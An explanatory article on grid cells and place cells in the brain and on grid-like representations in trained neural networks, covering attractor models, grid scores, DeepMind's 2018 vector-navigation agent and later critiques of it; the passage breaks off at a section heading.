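# Grid cells and learned maps of space in artificial agents

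## Grid cells, place cells and learning without labels

A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places. These places form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the whole area the animal moves through. Grid cells lie in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that supplies most of the input to the hippocampus, and researchers have found them in rats, mice, bats, monkeys and humans. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in one or a few locations. The two cell types make up much of what psychologists call a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places are arranged that an animal can use to find its way.

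An artificial agent, such as a program that steers a robot or a character in a simulated maze, can learn by trial and error which way to turn at each spot. To take a shortcut it has never tried, it needs some record of how the spots lie relative to one another. Neural networks can form such a record in their internal activity, sometimes without receiving positions as inputs or training targets. Researchers have also found grid-like units in some networks, meaning units whose activity across space resembles that of a grid cell by some stated measure. These findings are separate, because a network can hold a good map without any grid-like units, and grid-like units may form because the network's designers supplied position data.

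### From place cells to grid cells

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, recorded 76 cells in and around the hippocampus of 23 rats on a platform measuring 24 by 36 cm. Eight of the cells fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing one way. Eight cells were limited evidence for a theory, and the clearest of them fired only if an experimenter was holding the rat by the shoulder. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky nonetheless proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a spatial map, and that a rat without one would have to navigate by fixed rules, such as turning left at the junction. Decades of recordings have since confirmed that such cells, now called place cells, exist. O'Keefe shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with May-Britt and Edvard Moser, whose laboratory discovered grid cells.

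Place cells are a poor measure of distance because their firing locations reshuffle when a rat enters a different room. Two that fired side by side in the old room may fire far apart in the new one. The Mosers' group looked for something more general one step upstream, in the medial part of the entorhinal cortex. Recordings in small boxes had already shown cells there with several firing fields (patches of floor where the cell is active) but no clear order among them. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, let rats run in a circular enclosure two metres across and found that the fields formed a regular pattern. For each of 45 cells, they measured how far and in which direction the firing pattern had to shift to line up with itself. The six shortest shifts were almost equal in length, with a standard deviation of 3.2 cm within a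 cell, and pointed in directions about 60 degrees apart. The spacing ranged from 39 to 73 cm across cells. Longer shifts lined the pattern up again at multiples of the spacing, so the regularity ran across the whole floor.

The same team turned a cue card on the wall by 90 degrees, and the patterns of all 24 recorded cells turned with it, so landmarks anchor the lattice. But when the experimenters switched off the lights for 30 minutes, the lattice persisted with the same spacing, and its firing fields shifted only slightly. Something other than vision was maintaining the pattern, and the obvious candidate was the rat's own movement. However, Burak and Fiete (2009) point out in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* that rats in the dark can still smell and touch their surroundings. Such tests therefore don't show how long the lattice would last on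 movement alone.

### Four facts for a model to explain

A model that reproduces only the triangular firing pattern of grid cells can seem more successful than it is. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of theories of grid cells, lists four facts that a model should account for.

The firing fields of a grid cell form a hexagonal lattice. (Some authors write "triangular" for the same thing: each point has six nearest neighbours, all at one distance.)

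Grid cells come in modules. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a sideways shift. The shifts cover the full range of possibilities, so some of the module's cells are active wherever the animal stands. Hafting and colleagues had already seen this on a small scale. Among cells recorded at a single site, the standard deviation was 2.1 cm for spacing and 1.8 degrees for orientation, while the shifts were spread evenly.

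An animal's grid cells form several modules, each with its own lattice. Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, recorded up to 186 grid cells per rat and found that grid spacing increases in jumps along the entorhinal cortex. In one rat, the spacings clustered near 39, 48, 65 and 98 cm. The average ratio between one module's spacing and the next was about 1.42. They detected four modules, or possibly five, in any one animal. Their electrodes reached at most about half of the region's length, but they guessed that the full number is still below ten.

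Besides the ordinary grid cells there are conjunctive cells, which fire at the points of a lattice but only while the animal faces a particular direction. These cells have turned out to be the best clue to the mechanism.

### How a circuit can track position

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Over a short time Δt, an animal at position x with velocity v arrives at x + vΔt, and the sum of all such steps gives its position relative to its starting point. Gerbils can do this in the dark. A mother that has gone out to find a displaced pup runs straight back to where her nest was, even if experimenters have taken the nest away. If they rotate the cup she is sitting in by 37 degrees, too slowly for her to sense it, her route home is wrong by the same angle. The weakness of path integration is that every error stays in the sum.

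A brain or neural network represents a position x as a pattern of activity, g(x), and a step Δx has to turn g(x) into g(x + Δx). Dorrell and Whittington explain why this update is simple in a grid module, where the cells are shifted copies of one another. With place cells the update is trivial, since the active cell and the step together determine which cell comes next, but the animal needs a separate cell for each position. Cells with several irregular fields can cover many more positions through their combinations. The circuit must then learn, for every combination, which combination lies one step to the north, and what it learns applies only to that arrangement of fields. In a grid module the active cell and the step again determine the next cell, whichever of the active cell's many fields the animal is in.

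The leading proposal for the circuit that does this is the continuous attractor network. It is easiest to understand in the case of heading, which has only one dimension.

1. Order the cells in a ring by the heading at which each fires. They need not form a ring in the tissue, because only the wiring matters.
2. Let each cell excite its near neighbours, and let the population as a whole inhibit every cell. Activity then gathers into a single bump, whose cells support one another and suppress the rest.
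3. Because the wiring is the same all the way round, the bump is equally stable at every point. With nothing pushing it, it stays where it is and so stores the heading.
4. Add two further groups of cells, which receive input from the ring cell at the same heading. Cells in the clockwise group also need a signal that the animal is turning clockwise, and they connect back to the ring slightly further clockwise. The other group does the same for anticlockwise turns.
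5. When the animal turns clockwise, the clockwise group becomes more active, excitation arrives just ahead of the bump, and the bump slides forward. When the turn ends, the bump stops.

Experimenters have since found a ring of this kind in the fruit fly.

To track position, the model uses a sheet of neurons instead of a ring, so the activity can be pushed in any compass direction rather than only two. Burak and Fiete simulated a sheet of 128 by 128 neurons. Each neuron inhibits a surrounding band of others while the whole sheet receives steady excitation, which makes the activity break up into many bumps on a triangular lattice. Each neuron also has a preferred direction. It gets extra input when the animal moves that way, and its outgoing connections are shifted slightly that way across the sheet. When the animal is at rest, the opposing pushes cancel. When it runs east, the neurons that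 prefer east receive more input and the whole pattern moves across the sheet at a speed proportional to the animal's. A single neuron fires each time a bump passes over it, which happens each time the animal has covered one lattice spacing. The lattice that an experimenter plots for one grid cell therefore comes from the pattern moving across that cell.

Burak and Fiete wired opposite edges of the sheet together, so that a bump leaving on the right re-enters on the left, and drove the model with the recorded path of a real rat. Without noise, the accumulated error stayed under 15 cm over about 260 m and 20 minutes. When neurons fire irregularly, the pattern drifts even while the animal sits still. They estimated that a sheet of roughly 10,000 such neurons would take about 400 seconds to drift by half the lattice spacing, and that this time grows in proportion to the sheet's size. A sheet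 with free edges could match the noise-free result, but only after careful tuning. In badly tuned versions, the pattern failed to move at low running speeds or the whole lattice rotated.

In the attractor account, conjunctive cells shift the pattern of activity as the animal moves. In the main rival account, oscillatory interference, each grid cell gets its pattern separately, from rhythms that drift in and out of step as the animal moves. Dorrell and Whittington object that such models cannot explain conjunctive cells. Burak and Fiete objected that the brain's actual rhythms lose their timing within about a second, in which a running animal covers about a metre. Evidence about wiring now also supports the attractor account. Researchers used spike timing to estimate the connections between ordinary and conjunctive grid cells, and found the shift that step 4 requires. This is weaker evidence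 than traced connections, but it matches a specific prediction, and experiments that disrupt grid cells in animals also support the account.

### Why one module forms a torus

Move a rat by exactly one spacing along an axis of the lattice, and every cell in the module fires as it did before. *Hexagons all the way down*, a mathematical study of the grid code, uses a standard idealization that makes the reason plain. The firing rate of a cell at position x is, up to a constant and a scale,

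cos(k₁·(x − φ)) + cos(k₂·(x − φ)) + cos(k₃·(x − φ)),

the sum of three plane waves whose directions differ by 60 degrees. All cells of a module share the waves k₁, k₂ and k₃ and differ only in the offset φ. Any shift that brings all three waves back into step for one cell therefore does so for all of them.

The state of a module therefore depends only on where the animal is within one repeating tile, which can be drawn as a rhombus. When the animal walks off the right edge of the tile, the module's activity is the same as if the animal had re-entered on the left, and walking off the top is likewise equivalent to re-entering at the bottom. Joining the right edge of the rhombus to the left makes a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes the surface of a doughnut, which mathematicians call a torus.

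Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for a torus in recordings of hundreds of grid cells at once in three rats. They treated the firing rates of a module's cells at one instant as a point in a space with one dimension per cell, and collected many such points into a cloud. To find the cloud's shape, they grew a ball around each point and noted which holes lasted longest as the balls merged. A torus is one connected piece with two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, and the clouds from all six modules had these features while the rats foraged in an open box.

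The recordings from sleeping rats are stronger evidence because moving on a flat floor might impose some structure on the data. The torus persisted in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, and the cells kept their relative positions on it. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* describes the same shape in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. A feedforward circuit, which computes its pattern from incoming signals with no loops among its own cells, could also produce a torus. Gardner and colleagues concede this, but argue that only an attractor network would preserve the torus while the firing relations among place cells change, as they do in sleep.

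### Several modules as a number system

A single module has the same activity at positions a whole spacing apart, so it cannot fix a location alone, but several modules with different spacings can do so together. For example, a corridor might have positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, with one module of period 3 and another of period 4. Each module's state corresponds to the remainder when the position is divided by that module's period. Position 7 has remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4, so its code is (1, 3).

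| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module with period 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Module with period 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

No column repeats, so the code distinguishes twelve positions before it returns to (0, 0) at position 12. When the periods have no common factor, the range is their product, while the number of cells is only their sum. Here, seven cells cover twelve positions. Another module with period 5 would add five cells and extend the range to 60. Periods of 4 and 6 would give a range of only 12, because they share the factor 2.

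Movement is easy to add because each module updates independently. A step to the right raises each remainder by one, so (1, 3) becomes (2, 0). However, a small error in one module can shift the decoded position a long way. If the first remainder in (1, 3) is too high by one, the pair becomes (2, 3), which stands for position 11.

The same principle applies to real modules, although their phases are continuous and their spacings are not whole numbers. The model in *A theory of joint attractor dynamics in the hippocampus* has three modules with spacings of 64, 48 and 38.4 cm. These spacings fit three, four and five times into a 192 cm track, so the combined code first repeats after 192 cm, three times the largest spacing.

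### Rate maps and grid scores

A rate map shows how active a cell or unit is at each location. Gardner and colleagues split a square arena 1.5 m wide into bins of 3 by 3 cm, counted a cell's spikes in each bin, divided each count by the time the rat had spent there, and smoothed the result. They left out moments when the rat was nearly still. Rate maps for artificial units are made the same way, using average activation instead of spike rate.

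The grid score boils this picture down to one number. One first correlates the rate map with a copy of itself at every possible offset. The result, the autocorrelogram, has a peak at its centre, where the offset is zero, and for a grid cell six more peaks around it. One then usually cuts out the central peak, rotates the autocorrelogram, and correlates the rotated version with the original. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees and matches badly after 30, 90 or 150. A common form of the score is

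grid score = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀),

where r₆₀ is the correlation after a turn of 60 degrees, and so on. A square lattice scores below zero, because it matches itself at 90 degrees. So does a band cell, which fires in parallel stripes, since a turn of 30 degrees disturbs stripes less than a turn of 60.

A high score does not prove that a unit fires in a lattice. For example, a unit might have only three firing fields, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The offsets between fields are the triangle's three sides, each taken in both directions, which gives six offsets of equal length at 60-degree intervals. The autocorrelogram therefore shows a regular hexagon and the score is high, even though the map has no repeating pattern. This mistake is more likely in small arenas because only a few fields fit inside them. A true lattice would also produce outer rings of peaks in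 the autocorrelogram, so the direct measurements by Hafting and colleagues are better evidence than any score.

Among hundreds of units with smooth but random maps, a few will get high grid scores by chance, so a threshold means little without a comparison to shuffled data or an untrained network. Because the score rates each unit separately, it doesn't show whether the high-scoring units are shifted copies of one another, which is what makes a module useful. It can also miss real grid cells. On a track shaped like a wagon wheel, the cells that Gardner and colleagues recorded lost their strict regularity, but their joint activity still formed a torus.

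### What a network learns from

Most of the artificial systems that bear on these questions are recurrent networks, in which the internal activity at each step, called the latent state, depends on the previous state and the new input. If a network has a map, researchers would look for it in the latent state. Training adjusts the network's connections to reduce some error, and the choice of error determines how much of the map the designers built in.

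Researchers can train a network to output the agent's true location, or a code computed from it, such as the activity of simulated place cells. The error is the difference between this target and the network's output. A network that receives only velocities as input may still be given the correct answer at every step of training.

Training on self-motion uses no position target and requires only that the latent state be consistent with the movements. For example, the error might penalize a network for ending up in different states after two routes with the same net displacement. This gives the network less help than a position target would, but still some, because whoever adds up the movements to find the net displacement has computed a position relative to the start.

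A network can also learn by predicting what the agent will sense next from what it senses now and the action it takes. This is self-supervised learning, in which the targets come from the data rather than from human labels. In a world where every place looks different, the network wouldn't need a map, because a table of which view follows which would be enough. Perceptual aliasing, the problem that different places can look the same, creates the pressure to form a map. If two identical corridors lead to different rooms, the network can predict the next view well only if its latent state contains some information about how the agent got there.

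Reward is the most indirect training signal. The agent receives a number when it reaches a goal, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that led there more likely. The error has no term for the map, so a map forms only to the extent that it helps the agent earn reward. Designers often combine these methods, for instance by rewarding an agent for reaching goals while training one of its components on true positions, so one has to check how each component was trained before saying that the whole agent learned its map without labels.

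Testing for a map does take labels. After the network's connections are frozen, an experimenter trains a probe, which is a separate decoder, to predict the agent's true position from the latent state. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the units' activities. The experimenter fits it on some of the agent's journeys and measures its error on others. The labels never affect the network, so it can still be said to have learned without them. A successful probe shows that the latent state contains information about position, but not that the agent uses it. A powerful enough probe can also do much of the spatial computation itself, so it is worth running the same probe on an untrained network or on the raw inputs for comparison.

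### The engineered alternative

Roboticists have built maps without neural networks for decades, using methods called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). Engineers choose the form of the map in advance, such as a list of landmark coordinates, a floor plan of free and occupied squares, or a graph of the robot's past positions. As the robot moves, its software estimates the new position from the wheels or motion sensors. This is path integration, and it drifts in the same way. The software then compares the sensor readings with those expected from the map at that position, and corrects both the position and the map. When the robot returns to a place, the software can recognize the match and spread the correction over the whole route, which is called loop closure. Perceptual aliasing is a problem here too, because a false match between two similar corridors can distort the entire map.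 But because the map is explicit, an engineer can open it, measure its error in centimetres and find the bad match. With a latent state, researchers must train a probe before they can inspect the map.

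## DeepMind's navigation agent of 2018

The idea that artificial agents can develop something like grid cells became widely known on 9 May 2018, when researchers from University College London and DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, described a navigating agent in *Nature*. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to track its position and found grid-like units in it. They then built the network into an agent that found its way through simulated mazes and took shortcuts it had never tried. Edvard Moser, whose laboratory discovered grid cells, said the paper "came out of the blue, like a shot", according to Kwon's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

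Later work has weakened the comparison that made the agent famous, but its design is still in use. The grid network in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) has the same sequence of layers and the same number of recurrent units.

### Vector-based navigation

The team built the agent to test the theory that grid cells support vector-based navigation, in which an animal uses the distance and direction to a goal to head straight for it, even across ground it has never walked on. Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, worked out how a brain could obtain this distance and direction from grid cells, even when the goal is much further away than the largest grid spacing.

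In the corridor with modules of period 3 and 4, for example, suppose the animal is at position 2, with code (2, 2), and remembers that the goal has the code (1, 3), which is position 7. Subtracting module by module gives −1 and 1. In a module of period 3, −1 is the same as 2, so the result is (2, 1), the code for 5. The goal is five places to the right. (Seven places to the left has the same code, but would take the animal off the end of the corridor.) A walk from 3 to 8 also gives (2, 1), so a circuit that can do this subtraction can do it anywhere, including along routes the animal has never taken.

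Unlike a grid code, a place code doesn't give the distance between two places that are far apart. If no place cell fires at both, comparing their codes doesn't reveal whether they are one metre or ten metres apart. The theory therefore predicts that an agent with a grid code should be better at shortcuts than one with a place code.

### A network trained on true positions

The first stage had no mazes and no goals. Banino and colleagues simulated a rat foraging in a square arena 2.2 m wide. At each step the network received the rat's forward speed and the sine and cosine of its turning speed. These inputs went to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps from one step to the next. The LSTM had 128 units and fed a layer of 512 linear units, each of which simply computes a weighted sum of its inputs. From there, further connections led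 to the outputs, which were 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells. (A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular way.)

During training, each linear unit had a 50% chance of being set to zero at any given step. This technique, called dropout, prevents a network from relying on any single unit, so the information has to be spread over many.

The targets for the outputs came from the rat's true position. Before training, the researchers scattered the centres of the 256 place cells at random over the arena. With the rat at position x, the target for the cell centred on μᵢ was

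cᵢ = exp(−‖x − μᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the width of the firing field. Cells near the rat had high targets, distant ones had targets close to zero, and the whole set added up to one. A similar formula turned the true heading into targets h for the head-direction cells. Training then reduced the error

−Σᵢ cᵢ log yᵢ − Σⱼ hⱼ log zⱼ,

which is smallest when the network's outputs y and z equal the targets. The researchers also used the true place and head-direction codes to set the LSTM's starting state, so the network had the correct position at the start of each journey as well as a correction at every step.

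The network was trained by supervised learning, as the paper says. DeepMind's announcement, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Kumaran and colleagues, 2018), describes the grid-like units as having emerged "spontaneously". That is fair for the hexagonal pattern, because no term in the training error specifies a lattice. But the network learned the layout of the arena from labels. These were place-cell activities, which encode position, and anyone who knows the cells' centres can convert them back into coordinates.

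The defence of this set-up was biological. Place cells and head-direction cells appear in rat pups before mature grid cells do, so they might serve as a teaching signal in the brain too. A pup's place cells, however, have to get their information from the pup's own senses and movements, whereas the simulated ones got it from the simulator. (A later DeepMind model did without position targets.)

### How grid-like the units were

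After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Banino and colleagues made a rate map for each of the 512 linear units and computed its grid score. To set a threshold, they cut each map into its firing fields, moved the fields to random places, and scored the shuffled maps. A unit counted as grid-like if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, a threshold that averaged 0.37. Of the 512 units, 129 (25.2%) were grid-like, about five times as many as expected by chance.

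Another 10.2% of the units resembled head-direction cells, and 8.7% resembled border cells, which fire along the walls. When the team trained the network 100 times from different random starting points, the share of grid-like units averaged 23% and varied little. No grid-like units formed without dropout or similar constraints, so tracking position alone was not enough to produce them.

The spacing of the grid-like units ranged from 28 to 115 cm, with clusters at about 47, 70 and 106 cm. Each of these spacings was about 1.5 times the one before, close to the ratio of 1.42 that Stensola and colleagues measured in rats. The clusters look like modules, but the analysis covered only spacing, not orientation or shifts. The arena was also too small to give a dependable grid score for the wider patterns, since only about two periods fit between opposite walls at a spacing of 106 cm.

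The resemblance to grid cells was also limited to firing patterns. In the attractor account, grid cells track position through their connections with one another, which the agent's linear units lacked. The LSTM tracked position instead, and the grid-like patterns appeared one layer later, in linear units that only passed on its result. Cueva and Wei, who published at about the same time, found different patterns in their own recurrent networks, where the lattices followed the shape of the enclosure and were square in a square arena.

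### Adding vision, memory and reward

For the second stage, Banino and colleagues placed a three-part agent in DeepMind Lab, a simulator that shows mazes in the first person, like a video game.

The vision module was a convolutional network that estimated place-cell and head-direction activity from what the agent saw. The grid network had nearly the same design as before, but with 256 linear units. It no longer received the true starting position. Its inputs were noisy velocities and, on about 5% of steps, the vision module's estimate, which it needed whenever the simulator moved the agent to a new spot. The last part, the policy LSTM, chose among six actions and estimated future reward. Its inputs were the current image (processed by a second convolutional network), the latest reward and action, and two patterns of activity from the grid network's linear layer. The "current grid code" was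 the pattern at the agent's current location. The "goal grid code" was the pattern from the last time the agent had reached the goal, and consisted of zeros until the first visit.

The designers therefore built in the memory of the goal but did not program the subtraction. The policy LSTM received both codes and had to learn from reward how to use them.

Reward trained only the policy LSTM and its own image network. The vision module and the grid network still learned from true place and head-direction codes, with the same error function as in the first stage, and the parts did not share gradients (the values used to adjust a network's connections). The agent therefore learned to estimate its position from labels, although it is often described as a product of reinforcement learning. Each maze had a new layout, but the place-cell centres kept the same coordinates across episodes, so the network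 had already learned the coordinate system.

The grid network used vision to correct its estimate of position. After 15 seconds in a square arena 2.5 m wide, the estimate was off by 12 cm, despite the noise. Of the network's linear units, 21.4% were grid-like.

### Mazes and control agents

The square arena was a version of the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims until it finds a hidden platform. The agent explored until it found an unmarked goal, which earned it 10 points. It then reappeared at a random spot and had to find the goal again. Each episode lasted 90 seconds. Two harder tasks used multi-room mazes, 2.7 m across, with a new layout in every episode. The passages stayed open in the "goal-driven" task, while in "goal-doors" doors opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal, so the best route kept changing.

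The two main controls were a place cell agent and a plain reinforcement-learning agent known as A3C. The place cell agent's policy LSTM received true place-cell and head-direction activity instead of the grid codes, while A3C received neither kind of input. The table gives average points per episode, taken from the supplement to Banino and colleagues' paper. A professional game player also tried two of the tasks.

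| Test | Grid cell agent | Place cell agent | A3C | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square arena | 289 | 238 | 112 | – |
| Goal-driven maze | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
| Goal-doors maze | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Larger maze, no retraining | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | – |
| Sunburst shortcut maze | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 | – |

Scores are comparable only within a row because the tests differed in conditions such as episode length, which was 210 seconds in the larger maze. The grid cell agent scored highest on every test, and its lead over the place cell agent grew most where doors kept changing, as the theory predicts.

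Banino and colleagues called this performance "super-human" in their announcement. The human player had 10 practice episodes in each maze, a total of 15 minutes. The agents trained for a billion steps, or about 193 days at the simulator's 60 steps per second. In the supplement, Banino and colleagues more cautiously describe the comparison as useful mainly as a broad benchmark, since the player also had a lifetime of navigation experience.

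The A3C comparison has a similar weakness. A3C learned from reward alone, while the grid cell agent also had a component trained on true positions. Two other controls with large external memories also did poorly, but they had no position labels either. The grid cell agent's advantage could come from the extra supervision as much as from its grid-like code.

The place cell agent is a better control because it received perfect information about its position, but it still did worse. In the square arena, the team also tried place cells of several sizes, matched to the firing fields of the grid-like units, and these agents scored 212 and 225. Another control, the place cell prediction agent, had the same grid network as the winning agent but took its code from the place-cell and head-direction outputs instead of the linear layer. It also did substantially worse. The linear layer evidently represented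 position in a form that the policy LSTM could use more easily.

The grid-cell agent's advantage over the place-cell controls may not have come from its hexagonal firing patterns. Dropout makes the linear layer spread each position over many units, most of them with several firing fields, whereas the cells in every place-cell control had one field each. No control agent had a code that was equally spread out but without grid-like units. A version of the network trained without dropout would have been one candidate for this control, since it formed no grid-like units.

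### Shortcuts

Two mazes tested whether the agent could use a route it had never taken. The first was a straightened version of the sunburst maze, which the psychologist Edward Tolman had used with rats. Five parallel corridors led from the start to the goal side, but at first only the door to the fifth was open. Once the agent had reached the goal, all the doors opened, and the simulator put it back at the start, facing the same way as before. The grid cell agent usually chose the doors that led most directly to the goal, and scored about twice as much as either control.

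In the second maze, the double E-maze, the shortest corridors stayed closed at both ends throughout training, so no agent could enter them or look inside. The grid cell and place cell agents did about equally well with these corridors closed. Once all the corridors were open, the grid cell agent took the new short one, while the place cell agent kept to the longer routes it had learned. This is the clearest behavioural result in the paper, because the two agents performed similarly until a shortcut appeared.

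In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells*, Banino called the work "a proof of principle that grid cells are used for taking shortcuts". Stefan Leutgeb, a neurobiologist at the University of California, San Diego, told the magazine that there was a very good case for vector navigation as a possible function of grid cells, but that the agent showed only one way it could work and didn't prove that animals navigate that way.

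### Tests of the goal code

Banino and colleagues' main claim is that an agent with grid cells can navigate by vectors. They conclude that the grid-like code gives the agent "a Euclidean spatial metric and associated vector operations", meaning it can measure straight-line distances and directions and calculate with them. They offer four pieces of evidence from inside the agent.

The researchers first gave the agent a false goal. After it had reached the real goal six times in the square arena, they replaced the stored goal code with the code of a random place it had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled there, much as a rat in a water maze searches where the platform used to be. This showed that the goal code was enough to specify a destination.

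Training agents without any goal code lowered their average score in the square arena to 123, not far above the 112 of plain A3C. This confirms that the agent needed to remember the goal, but it would have needed to do so whatever form the goal code took.

In the third test, the researchers trained a linear decoder to predict the distance and direction to the goal from the policy LSTM's activity, which should contain both if the LSTM calculates a vector. They tested the decoder on the steps shortly after the agent had reappeared somewhere new, when it had no learned route to follow. The correlation between decoded and true values was 0.17 higher for distance and 0.22 higher for direction than in the place cell agent. In the goal-driven maze, the differences were 0.44 and 0.52. When the decoded values were less accurate, the agent also tended to head for the goal less accurately. This correlation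 was weak (about 0.22), but it suggests that the agent was using the information.

The last test, silencing, was the only one aimed at the grid-like units themselves. An agent that has never lost part of its goal code might simply fail when it does, so the team trained an agent with a changing 20% of the code switched off. They then silenced either the quarter of the units with the highest grid scores or a random quarter. Banino and colleagues report that the agent averaged 126.1 with the high-scoring units silenced and 152.5 with the random units silenced, or about 13 and 15 visits to the goal per episode. Decoding of distance was also less accurate with the high-scoring units silenced, with a correlation of 0.38 against 0.45. When the team silenced 64 units that had several firing fields but low grid scores, the agent scored 151.7.

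The units with high grid scores mattered more than the others, but not by much. In the supplement, the researchers call the effect relatively small and suggest that the agent had learned to cope with missing units during training, which an animal with a brain lesion could not have done. The comparison is also flawed. When the researchers silenced units at random, they spared those strongly tuned to head direction, because the agent needs them, but they don't describe doing the same when they silenced units with high grid scores. In the first-stage network, 11% of the grid-like units were also tuned to direction, so some of the difference may come from lost information about heading. DeepMind nevertheless announced that the experiments had shown grid-like representations to be "critical" for vector-based navigation, a stronger claim than a difference of two or three visits can support.

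### The comparison with noise

The strength of the silencing test also depends on whether units with high grid scores resembled grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, concluded that they did not. They compared the 25 most grid-like units from the rate maps in the *Nature* paper with the 25 most grid-like cells in each of two sets of recordings from animals. The real cells had regular hexagonal lattices, while the artificial units had smooth patches of activity in a much looser arrangement.

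They then compared the units with low-pass filtered noise, which is random noise with the fine detail removed. To make a noise map, they added waves of random strength running in all directions, left out every wave shorter than 16 pixels, and cropped the result to a square 40 pixels wide. Each map contains rounded blobs of roughly similar size, with no underlying lattice. As a group, the units in DeepMind's network scored no higher than these maps.

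The two tests used different baselines, which may explain why 129 units passed the original test despite this finding. Shuffling moves each firing field to a random place, so some fields end up crowded together and others far apart. The blobs in filtered noise are more evenly spaced, because the shortest waves allowed set a typical distance between them. At most two and a half of those waves fit across the map, and a few evenly spaced blobs will sometimes form a rough hexagon. A network whose units have smooth maps with fairly evenly spaced fields could therefore easily score above the shuffled baseline without containing any lattices. By 2026, Dorrell and Whittington were describing the units as "somewhat griddy" and repeating the concern about noise.

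Sorscher and colleagues also tried to predict the rate maps of 778 neurons from the entorhinal cortex of rats, using weighted combinations of artificial units. Units from DeepMind's 2018 network did about as well as those from their own model, which had much clearer hexagons, but so did random maps that matched only the basic statistics of the recordings. A good fit to the whole population of entorhinal neurons is therefore weak evidence that a network contains grid cells.

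None of this changes the maze scores. The agent still found the shortcuts, and it still went to the wrong place when given the false goal code. But the noise comparison undermines the explanation, because a code that looks like smoothed noise may have supported the same behaviour. Such a spread-out code can still carry accurate information about position, and the policy LSTM had a billion steps to learn to decode it.

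### Beyond the wall of the arena

The second criticism from Sorscher and colleagues concerns path integration. They removed a wall of the training arena and let the simulated animal walk past where it had stood. The network's units usually kept the activity they had reached at the boundary, and the position estimate stopped following the animal. By contrast, grid cells in real animals keep firing in new places when experimenters remove a wall.

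A 10 cm step east changes an animal's position by the same amount wherever it starts, so a network that had learned the general rule for adding up movements should keep tracking position beyond the arena wall. DeepMind's network learned an update that worked inside the 2.2 m square where it had training targets. No place-cell centre lay outside that square, and the network never had to represent a position there. Weight decay, a penalty on large connection weights, helped a simpler network keep tracking position outside the arena.

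The network that failed in Sorscher and colleagues' test received only velocities. The agent, by contrast, succeeded when Banino and colleagues froze all its connections and extended the maze from 2.7 to 4.25 m in one direction, though it could see the walls and received corrections from its vision module. Its score shows that the whole agent could cope with a longer maze, but not that its grid network was tracking position correctly in the added part.

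## The dispute over whether path integration produces grid cells

In 2018, two results seemed to show networks acquiring grid-like units because they had learned to track position. One was DeepMind's agent, and the other came from Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*. For several years afterwards, two groups argued about what such results meant. Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and others at Stanford held that path integration, together with a few plausible constraints, leads to hexagonal grids. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete, who with Yoram Burak had built the attractor model described earlier, replied that the grids came from the position targets the Stanford researchers had chosen. Both sides agree that the networks track position and that some of them contain hexagonal units.

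### Square grids in a square room

Cueva and Wei trained a recurrent network of 100 units to compute a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. The training error was the squared difference between the network's two outputs and the true coordinates, so this network also learned from a position target. Each unit's activity could be negative or positive because it passed through the tanh function, which ranges from −1 to 1.

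After training, some units fired in regular lattices, and others fired in bands parallel to a wall, along the edges of the arena, or in irregular patches. The lattices were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas, whereas a rat's grid cells form a hexagonal lattice even in a square box. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have usually lived in enclosures of several shapes, and suggested testing whether a rat raised in a single square enclosure would develop square grids. The network's lattices also had few periods and didn't come in a range of spacings, so the network had no equivalent of the several grid-cell modules found in animals.

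Position tracking alone didn't produce even these lattices. Cueva and Wei had to add noise to the units and set the speed input to zero for much of the time (90% in one example), which forced the network to hold its position in memory. The lattices formed only when they also penalized the squared activity of the units, as a stand-in for the energy that neurons use.

The network had some lifelike features that nobody had designed. Units that fired along walls appeared early in training, and units that fired in lattices appeared later. Rat pups show the same order, with border cells present at about two weeks and grid cells mature at about four. The network's position error stayed stable on journeys at least 10,000 times longer than those used in training. The network had no sensor for walls, but the animal could not walk through them, so its pattern of movement changed near a wall. The network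 used this change to correct its position estimate.

### How the targets can produce a lattice

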